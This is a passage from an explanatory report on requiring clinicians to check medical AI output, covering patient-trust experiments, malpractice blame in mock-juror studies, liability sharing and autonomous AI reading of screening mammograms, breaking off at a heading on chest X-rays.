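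Participants rated advice credited to both a doctor and AI no higher than advice credited to AI alone. A second study, with 1,230 people chosen to represent the UK population, had the same result. In that study, participants who saw the combined label were told that the advice came from an AI chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had "revised and supplemented". This is close to what clinicians would do under a verification requirement, and it is the most direct comparison of checked and unchecked AI in these experiments.

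The first study had 350 people in each group, so the check is unlikely to have raised perceived reliability by more than about 0.2 standard deviations, although the study could have missed a smaller rise. The result may not apply to a diagnosis from a patient's own doctor, because participants judged general advice given to a stranger by a doctor they knew nothing about.

The prostate biopsy survey seems to contradict this result, since patients there were far more comfortable with a check than without one. The difference may come from how the researchers asked. People who consider both arrangements can see that only one has a safeguard, while people who see only one label may react mainly to the word "AI". Patients normally receive one result with one label, so the experiments by Reis and colleagues are closer to practice.

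Other research gives some support to the idea that a clinician's check raises trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review by Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), includes a prospective German trial in which patients with prostate cancer trusted AI more when a physician controlled it. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents for clinical trials, respondents trusted AI working alone the least and people working without AI the most. Human involvement therefore seems able to restore some of the trust lost when AI is used, at least when people think about the alternatives.

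Later experiments also found that mentioning AI lowers trust, but they did not test the effect of a clinician's check. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a follow-up by Reis and colleagues with 1,276 adults, people rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 when AI was not mentioned, 3.66 when the doctor used AI only for administration, and 3.62 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. Fear of a wrong diagnosis can hardly explain the lower rating for administrative use. People may have taken any use of AI as a sign that the doctor was less capable or less caring.

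Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, found a much larger effect among 1,762 US adults. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's intention to see a doctor averaged 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.34 when it said the doctor made moderate use of AI, and 0.63 when it said the doctor used no AI. The descriptions gave ChatGPT as an example and said the doctor used AI to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments. Participants may have imagined a doctor typing their symptoms into a public chatbot, which would worry many people more than a specialised tool in a hospital.

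In all these experiments, people learn about the AI in a sentence or two and have few other facts to judge the doctor by. People thinking of a doctor they know may be more relaxed about AI. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, focus group participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Some based this on relationships built over many years. They could be wrong about how they would react, but an experiment with an invented doctor can't measure the effect of a long relationship.

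*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a 2026 experiment, found that people considered advice more credible when it came from a nurse than when it came from AI. That effect was modest compared with the effect of the advice matching their intuition. A clinician's name may therefore do little to persuade patients to follow correct but counterintuitive advice.

### Messages that AI has drafted

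Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated the effect of AI's writing from the effect of telling people about it. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system read imaginary messages and replies about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either GPT-3.5, now an old model, or physicians had written each reply. The researchers randomly assigned each reply a statement that AI had written it, a statement that a human had written it, or no statement, so some statements were false.

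On a five-point scale, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with those written by humans. The AI's replies were usually longer and more detailed. But regardless of who wrote the reply, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the statement named AI as the author than when it named a human, and 0.09 points lower than when there was no statement.

Participants' preference for AI-written text outweighed the negative effect of the AI label. If the two effects are added, a reply written by AI and labelled as such would score about 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply labelled as such. Of the participants who saw the AI statement, 78.0% were satisfied, compared with 82.0% of those who saw the human one. A hospital therefore has little reason to hide AI drafting for fear of upsetting patients.

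Participants were about as satisfied with messages that did not say who wrote them as with messages attributed to a human. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people may assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise, though they did not ask participants what they assumed. If so, a patient who receives an unlabelled AI draft may trust it as the doctor's own words and never wonder whether anyone checked it.

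The study measured satisfaction rather than trust, and it did not compare doctor-checked drafts with unchecked ones. In a follow-up survey of preferred wording, the most popular of five statements, the first choice of 33% of respondents, said that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". This wording is short and reassuring, but it could describe either a message the doctor rewrote or one the doctor approved at a glance.

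Some health systems tell patients about the check. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, UC San Diego Health tells patients that part of a message "was generated automatically" and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. The hospital can check this statement against its records. It would be false for any message that the physician sent unchanged, and patients still couldn't tell from the word "reviewed" whether the physician had opened the chart.

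### From imagined cases to real results

None of these experiments measured trust among patients whose own results a clinician had checked under a real requirement. The biopsy survey and the Belgian study included people with prostate cancer, but asked them about a hypothetical use of AI. People may react differently to a real result if they are frightened, know the doctor, or can call the clinic with a question.

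Other researchers have pointed out the same gap. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on a review of AI and empathy in health care, notes that no study in that review measured trust directly. It calls for trials that compare AI-supported communication with ordinary communication and record what patients do, such as whether they ask for confirmation or follow the treatment plan. According to epocrates, Duong and colleagues, who studied consumers' views on trust in medical AI, also want their findings tested in actual care.

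Hospitals whose rules require a check on every AI result would struggle to compare checked with unchecked results, but they could still measure how telling patients about the check affects trust. For example, a clinic that checks every AI-drafted message could tell all its patients that AI wrote the draft, and tell a random half that a doctor reviewed it. Both statements would be true, and no patient would receive less care. If knowing about the review raised trust by 0.29 standard deviations, the same size as the label effect in the first study by Reis and colleagues, about 190 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

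The clinic should also record whether patients call to confirm the advice, seek a second opinion or follow the plan. Schaffernak and colleagues found that people's trust could fall without much change in their willingness to follow advice, so a trust questionnaire alone might overstate or understate how useful the check is. This design would measure the value of knowing about the check, but not whether the check made the message safer.

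### Trust in a check that patients cannot see

Patients have good reason to trust a clinician's check if it is roughly the check they have in mind. Karger's participants wanted the radiologist to reach an independent diagnosis. A radiologist who edits an AI draft is not diagnosing independently, but the report may look the same to the patient. The physicians who checked draft replies in the simulated inbox missed about two-thirds of the serious errors, but a patient who hears that a doctor reviewed a message may assume the doctor would have caught a dangerous mistake.

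In Kirchberger's survey, however, 81.1% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI without questioning its results. Nicholson Price, a co-author of the choice experiment, also doubts that clinicians will always have the time or skill to check AI output, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*.

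A hospital could also raise trust without making care safer. People in the German experiments trusted a doctor more if the doctor gave an opinion before seeing the AI's diagnosis. But Everett and colleagues found no clear difference in physicians' accuracy between judging before and after seeing the AI's output, so a hospital would be going beyond the evidence if it advertised judging first as protection against AI errors.

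Vague statements make this problem worse because they let patients imagine a more careful check than they get. "A radiologist read your whole scan before seeing the AI's result" is much more informative than "a radiologist reviewed your result". A hospital that has tested its own clinicians with planted errors could also publish the percentage they caught. Patients would need some help interpreting that figure, since a low percentage matters less if the AI is rarely wrong.

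More precise statements about the check might reduce trust. To measure by how much, researchers could show two groups the same AI diagnosis and tell both that a doctor had checked it. They would also tell the second group how often the AI errs and that doctors doing this check catch about half of its errors. If the second group trusted the diagnosis much less, the first group had probably assumed the check was better than it is.

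## Disagreement between clinician and AI, and blame for errors

Requiring doctors to check AI output can create a record that the AI flagged something and the doctor rejected it. If a radiologist working without AI misses a small bleed, the hospital has only the scan and the report, and experts can argue over whether a careful colleague would have seen it. If an AI tool flagged the bleed, the patient's lawyer can also point out that the radiologist dismissed a correct warning.

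*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that an abnormality can become obvious even to lay jurors once someone points it out, and that it is then difficult to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. This is an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. An AI flag makes the defence even harder, because the software pointed out the abnormality before the harm occurred.

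*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians about AI that explains its advice. One was concerned about how documenting a decision to accept or reject the advice could affect their liability. All ten worried that doctors who relied on AI without thinking critically could be negligent.

### When the radiologist is less worried than the AI

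Patients can react to a disagreement even when nothing has gone wrong. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Participants read the results in a report and in a transcript of a follow-up conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions, which differed in whether AI was involved and whether its reading of the scan was more or less concerning than the radiologist's.

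The low-risk result was a 7 mm nodule, "probably benign", with a 1% to 2% risk of cancer and a recommendation to repeat the scan in six months. The medium-risk result was a 9 mm nodule, "suspicious", with a 5% to 15% risk and a recommendation for immediate further imaging.

| Result | Agreement with the radiologist's recommendation (1 to 6) | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) | Chose the follow-up the radiologist recommended |
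|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | 4.57 | 7.45 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: both low risk | 4.55 | 7.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist: medium risk, AI: low risk | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist: low risk, AI: medium risk | 4.01 | 6.82 | 47.9% |

The radiologist who disagreed with a more worrying AI result gave the same advice as the radiologist working alone, but showing participants that result lowered their agreement with the advice by 0.56 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Participants were no more confident when the radiologist and the AI agreed, and on average they did not mind when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI did.

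Agreement varied with participants' general preferences about their health. Compared with people who had no strong preference, the roughly 40% who preferred to do everything possible agreed with the more cautious radiologist by 0.82 points more, and the 19% who preferred to do only what was necessary agreed by 0.43 points less. But this second group did not favour the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI.

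Some of this reaction is reasonable, because a patient who learns that one of two readings put the risk at 5% to 15% has new information and could want the extra scan without thinking less of the radiologist. However, participants' rating of the radiologist also fell, by 0.63 points, so some of them did hold the disagreement against the radiologist.

Madanay and colleagues call the 2 mm difference small and expect larger differences to provoke stronger reactions, but they did not test this. The 2 mm also moved the nodule into a higher risk category, so participants may have reacted more to the word "suspicious" than to the measurement. Participants did not know how often the AI or the radiologist was right. They came from the general public, and smokers who have real screening scans might be even less willing to wait six months.

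### Which kind of involvement protects a hospital

People may react differently after a patient is harmed. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two vignette experiments about adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. Participants rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action against it.

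The first experiment had 299 participants, most of them in the UK. The average responsibility rating was 4.67 when the event involved only a doctor, 5.10 when it involved a doctor and AI, and 5.80 when it involved only AI. The gap between a doctor alone and AI alone was about 0.7 standard deviations. The likelihood of complaining and of taking legal action rose in the same order. Group differences accounted for about 9% of the variation in responsibility ratings, 8% in the likelihood of complaining, and 6% in the likelihood of taking legal action.

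The second experiment, with 602 participants, compared three ways for a doctor to work with AI, as defined in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the doctor has only a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the doctor reviews or builds on the AI's output. In interactive collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and works the AI's input into it.

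| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Most requirements to check AI output amount to sequential collaboration, which did little to protect the hospital from blame. Ratings were slightly lower than for AI alone, but the differences could be due to chance, and all three ratings were clearly higher than for a doctor alone.

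Interactive collaboration reduced responsibility and complaints to about the level for a doctor alone. The evidence on legal action is weaker because the fall from 4.62 to 4.09 was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the 0.51-point gap in responsibility between sequential and interactive collaboration is unlikely to be due to chance.

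These results fit the finding that patients want the doctor to form an independent opinion. But Choi and colleagues asked only about the hospital, and participants may have blamed it less because they blamed the doctor more. If so, a hospital that adopted interactive collaboration would reduce its own risk by increasing its doctors' risk. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That would be misleading if their doctors were only approving AI drafts.

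### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how people blame doctors for errors in an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed in a stroke patient or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

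| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors judged the radiologist's mistake most harshly when the AI had been right, even though the mistake was the same every time. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI is always right. He reports that when people are told it can be wrong, they are more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

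Error rates could therefore matter in a real trial. In the US veterans' teleradiology programme, nearly four in five of the tool's alerts were false. A radiologist there who was sued for rejecting an alert could use that figure to show the jury that rejecting an alert was usually correct.

The same research group then tested whether the timing of the radiologist's reading matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

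Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist looked at it first without AI, then again with the AI's result. In the first group, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the study appeared in Nature Health on 10 March 2026.

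The radiologist in the second version judged first and also looked twice, so jurors may have been rewarding either one. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but this is hard to reconcile with the case, in which the radiologist rejected the AI's finding. Jurors may instead have thought that a radiologist who looked only once had not taken the AI's warning seriously.

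Judging first did not clearly make doctors more accurate in the earlier trials, so a hospital that adopted this practice could reduce its radiologists' legal risk without making patients any safer.

### Rejecting advice that matches standard care

Blame may also depend on whether the doctor's decision follows usual practice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave participants a case in which a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

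The participants were 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

| AI's recommendation and doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
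| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In all three groups, doctors who rejected the AI's advice got significantly lower ratings only when the advice matched standard care. These doctors had gone against both the AI and standard care. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors had to go against either the AI or standard care, and the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were similar.

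Guidelines may therefore offer some protection to a doctor who overrides a flag. If they advise against a biopsy for the kind of cyst the thyroid specialist sees, rejecting the flag is standard care. But the experiment used a single case about a drug dose, and its participants rated reasonableness but did not decide on a verdict.

### When a needless biopsy is the safer choice for the doctor

Suppose the thyroid tool flags a nodule, and accepting the flag means ordering a biopsy. The specialist's personal risk then depends on whether they order it and whether the AI is right.

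| | AI right: the nodule is malignant | AI wrong: the nodule is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts the flag | The patient gets a prompt diagnosis, and the doctor has little to fear. | The patient has a needless biopsy, but the doctor can point to the flag as the reason. |
| Doctor overrides the flag | Treatment starts late, and the record shows that the doctor rejected a correct warning. | The patient avoids a biopsy. The doctor has to justify the decision, and may never learn that it was right. |

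The mock-juror experiments tested only doctors who overrode a correct flag, so nobody knows how harshly jurors would judge a doctor who followed an incorrect flag and ordered a needless biopsy. The chemotherapy experiment suggests jurors might be lenient, because participants considered it fairly reasonable to accept the AI's advice even though the patient was harmed.

Let *q* be the chance that the nodule is malignant, given everything the specialist knows. Let *L* be the personal cost to the specialist of overriding a correct flag, and *B* the personal cost of ordering a needless biopsy. Overriding is personally riskier when:

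**qL > (1 − q)B**

Rearranging gives:

**q > B / (L + B)**

If *L* is 100 times *B*, the specialist is safer ordering a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above about 1%. If a delayed diagnosis is 20 times as harmful to the patient as a needless biopsy, the biopsy is worthwhile for the patient only when the chance is above about 4.8%. At a chance of 2%, the specialist would therefore be safer ordering the biopsy, but the patient would be better off without it. Both ratios are assumptions. Any time the specialist spends documenting an override would widen the gap between the two thresholds.

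Most of this incentive exists without AI, because missing a cancer is always riskier for a doctor than ordering an unnecessary test. In the first mock-juror experiment, the AI's correct flag raised the share of jurors who sided with the patient by about a third, from 56% to 75%. If *L* also rose by a third, the specialist's threshold would fall only from about 1% to 0.75%. But a flag could also make patients more likely to sue, which mock-juror experiments cannot measure. A flag also forces new decisions, since without the tool the specialist might never have considered a biopsy for what looked like a harmless cyst.

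Accepting a flag is not always the safer choice. In the stroke case, a clinician who accepted a false alarm would withhold t-PA from a patient who needed it. That patient could end up disabled and sue over the missed treatment, so *B* might be almost as large as *L*.

Some evidence suggests that a permanent record affects what doctors do. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), an earlier pilot by Bernstein and colleagues, six radiologists read chest X-rays with AI results, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The AI results falsely flagged eight X-rays that showed no cancer. Radiologists called these X-rays abnormal 51.4% of the time without AI, 80.5% when they saw the flag but believed the AI result would not be saved, and 86.0% when they believed it would be.

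The 5.5-percentage-point difference suggests that some radiologists were avoiding a recorded disagreement. It is small compared with the 29-point rise that occurred even when they expected no record, so automation bias was probably the bigger problem. Six radiologists and eight X-rays are too few for a precise estimate.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-juror experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. He said that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, and that everyone pays higher healthcare costs.

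### Who should answer for the AI's mistakes

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that the requirement shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. They point out that doctors already work at the limits of their time and attention, and must now also find errors in systems whose workings they can't see. They argue that the requirement effectively makes doctors the final guarantors of these systems' safety, and that it depends on the fragile assumption that doctors can reliably detect complex errors while caring for patients.

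*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues (2024), warns that clinicians could bear the legal consequences of AI recommendations that they don't control or understand well enough. It adds that this could worsen the distress clinicians feel after a patient comes to harm.

*Clinician in the AI Loop*, from Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises makers of medical AI, says manufacturers use the clinician's check to pass risk on to users. It says they often don't make clear whether clinicians may rely on the AI output or must first evaluate the case independently. A doctor who relied on the output could then be liable for its errors. Hardian recommends that manufacturers instead prove that clinicians can rely on their products, an approach in which it has a commercial interest.

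An experiment outside medicine suggests how blame might shift. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided fault between a victim, an AI system, the person using it and the organisation that deployed it. A third of them assigned some fault to the AI. When told that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often moved that fault to the user or the victim. In a hospital, the user would usually be the doctor. The developer was not an option, so the experiment does not show whether participants would have blamed the developer instead.

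In a commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that doctors should remain accountable. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their argument. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but say that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. They write that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation".

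Parsons and Rodman also think that accountability improves decisions. A clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. One who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if the outcome is bad.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to making doctors guarantee the AI's accuracy, while Parsons and Rodman want doctors to answer for the treatment. These positions are largely compatible because they concern different questions. Whether a thyroid nodule is malignant is a question of fact that the AI may get wrong, while whether to biopsy a frail 85-year-old for a 5% chance of cancer is a treatment decision. A doctor who approves a draft after two seconds does not meet Parsons and Rodman's condition for real ownership of a decision, which is that the clinician still reasons about it.

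Parsons and Rodman's argument conflicts with that of Toro-Tobon and colleagues when a treatment decision depends on an AI finding that the doctor could not realistically have checked. Suppose a software update causes an AI tool to overestimate how fast thyroid nodules are growing, and a surgeon who relies on its measurements removes half of a healthy thyroid. The surgeon reasoned sensibly from a false finding. If clinicians must own the outcomes of their decisions, as Parsons and Rodman argue, the surgeon should answer for the operation. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' argument suggests that the developer should.

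The two sides also imply different views of how having something to lose affects a doctor's judgement. Parsons and Rodman expect it to make doctors more careful on the patient's behalf, but the thyroid example shows how it could lead them to protect themselves instead. Both effects are plausible. To find out which is stronger, researchers would need to compare the treatment decisions of doctors who face different levels of liability.

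Part of the conflict disappears if someone can be accountable without paying damages. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, and the duties of institutions and regulators. The surgeon could explain the decision to the patient and answer for it to the medical board, while the developer paid for the harm the faulty update caused.

### Sharing liability

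One way to share responsibility is to give each party the duties it can carry out. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers define what a system is for, document its limitations and validate updates. Hospitals would test it locally, train staff, monitor it and respond to incidents, and clinicians would interpret its output for the individual patient. In the surgeon's case, the developer would be responsible for the faulty update. The hospital would be responsible if its monitoring should have caught the problem, and the surgeon would be responsible for ignoring signs in the patient that contradicted the measurement.

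Agyei proposes a similar division of duties over an AI system's whole life, along with arrangements for investigating incidents and compensating patients. The law does not necessarily require these measures already. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the American Medical Association published its own framework at the end of October 2026. It sets out how the association thinks different parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. The association represents physicians, who have an obvious interest in how that responsibility is assigned.

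Dividing the duties does not settle cases in which several parties were at fault or nobody can identify the cause. *Diffused responsibility* suggests "risk pooling", in which the parties share the financial liability according to the risk in each case. For example, the developer, the hospital and the doctor's insurer might pay 50%, 30% and 20% of a settlement. This could spare the patient having to prove which of them caused the harm. The paper also recommends places where patients can complain and have their harm recognised, and where mistakes can be forgiven.

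Sharing liability would also change how doctors respond to flags. In the thyroid example, the specialist's threshold for a biopsy was about 1%, compared with about 4.8% for the patient, because the specialist's loss from overriding a correct flag was 100 times the loss from a needless biopsy. If the specialist bore only a fifth of the loss from overriding a correct flag, the ratio would fall to 20 and the specialist's threshold would rise to match the patient's. With a much smaller share, the specialist would have too little reason to take a flag seriously. Setting the right share would be difficult because part of the loss is stress, damage to reputation and the risk of a medical board's investigation, which an insurance pool cannot take over.

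## Checking only some cases, or none

Hospitals can reduce the number of AI outputs that clinicians check. Under selective review, clinicians check only some outputs, chosen by risk or by the AI's confidence. Under autonomous reporting, the AI issues results that no clinician has checked. Most of the evidence on reducing human review comes from breast screening, where radiologists read large numbers of mammograms, nearly all of them normal.

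### One radiologist or two

Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany the two work independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading, and later excluded 19. That left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

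The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

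| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not much worse than double reading, with "much worse" defined in advance as 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed. ecancer reports that AI reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12%, but the trial doesn't establish this, because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

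The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, while about 82 and 93 women, respectively, had interval cancers. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman.

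The final results confirm that AI reduced radiologists' workload. The commonly cited 44% reduction in readings comes from an interim analysis published in 2023.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial did not test removing the check. If the AI gave a low score to a mammogram that showed a cancer, one radiologist still had a chance to see it. Most women also had one reader instead of two, but that reader had help from the AI, which may have made up for the loss of the second reader.

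A programme can go slightly further and have the AI replace the second radiologist for every woman, which still leaves one radiologist reading every mammogram. The Berlin company Vara has European approval to sell its software for this purpose. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

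In September 2026 Vara received a CE mark for software that reports some mammograms on its own. The mark allows the company to sell the software as a medical device in the European Union. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes it as the first clearance of its kind in breast screening. Other specialties already had autonomous tools. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal images for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them.

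Under the new certificate, Vara's AI can report a mammogram without a radiologist if it classifies the mammogram as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read every other mammogram. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it does not apply to a woman who sees a doctor because she has found a lump.

The certificate does not require anyone to use the software this way. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that this use depends on national guidelines and clinical readiness, and that Vara does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

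Vara also built a system, ATMON, that sets and monitors each site's operating point, the cut-off that determines which mammograms the AI clears. It also tracks changes in X-ray equipment, the health of the system, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these signals move outside set limits, ATMON halts autonomous reporting and returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU AI Act will require for such devices from August 2028. In Baum and Laux's terms, it gives radiologists a switch to halt the AI at a whole site rather than a gate for each mammogram. Halting the AI would protect women screened afterwards, but women whose mammograms it had already cleared would benefit only if the programme had radiologists read them.

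### The evidence behind the certificate

Vara points to a study called PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe. Stefan Bunk is Vara's chief technology officer. The study included 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. (The Next Web says the paper does not contain this figure, but it does. It is the number left after the researchers excluded 1,276 of 463,094 women.)

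Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use Vara's software. The software tagged some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it.

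As The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, not autonomous reporting. The most relevant result is that radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms (56.7%) that the AI had tagged as normal. That is about one in 5,800, compared with one in 160 across the whole study.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Radiologists with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than those without it, and would have recalled 15.0% fewer women. In the AI group, the alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while only 20 cancers were in the tagged mammograms. This suggests a programme could stop reading the tagged mammograms and still find more cancers than it does today, as long as it used the alerts.

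However, the 45 cancers are only the ones that radiologists found. If the AI and both radiologists missed a cancer, it would appear later as an interval cancer, which the study does not yet report.

The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms when at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, and 2.3 when neither did. Radiologists chose which viewer to use, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed in other ways. If the higher rate is closer to the truth, radiologists paying full attention would have found about 61 cancers among the tagged mammograms instead of 45.

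Other parts of the argument for autonomous reporting rely only on Vara's own statements. The company says it has monitored every case for seven years, but its announcement doesn't give the results or the thresholds at which the AI would be stopped. The Next Web reports that Vara has not named the outside body that assessed the product. Vara's documents also give different figures for the share of the German screening programme that uses its software, from roughly 50% to more than 60%.

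### How many readings each arrangement needs

The table shows the total number of mammogram readings radiologists would have to do if a programme screened 10,000 women. It leaves out discussions of suspicious cases. The last row assumes that the AI can clear 60% of mammograms, a hypothetical figure close to the share tagged in PRAIM.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 10,000 × 2 | 20,000 |
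| Two radiologists read one mammogram in ten, and one reads the rest | 1,000 × 2 + 9,000 × 1 | 11,000 |
| One radiologist reads everything, and AI is the second reader | 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 |
| AI clears 6,000 alone, two radiologists read 1,000 and one reads 3,000 | 1,000 × 2 + 3,000 × 1 | 5,000 |

An arrangement like MASAI's saves 9,000 of the 20,000 readings, or 45%, while a radiologist still looks at every mammogram. Autonomous reporting saves another 6,000. So more than half of the possible saving doesn't require removing the check.

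Skipping the mammograms that the AI tags as normal reduces reading time by less than it reduces the number of readings, because those mammograms are quicker to read on average. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, the 60% tagged normal would take up about 47% of the reading time.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, warn that removing normal cases could make radiologists' work more tiring, because only difficult cases would remain. Radiologists who rarely see a normal image may also become less confident about calling one normal, and trainees may not learn to do so. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal cases back in, though this would reduce the saving.

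### Chest X-rays in Lithuania and Britain

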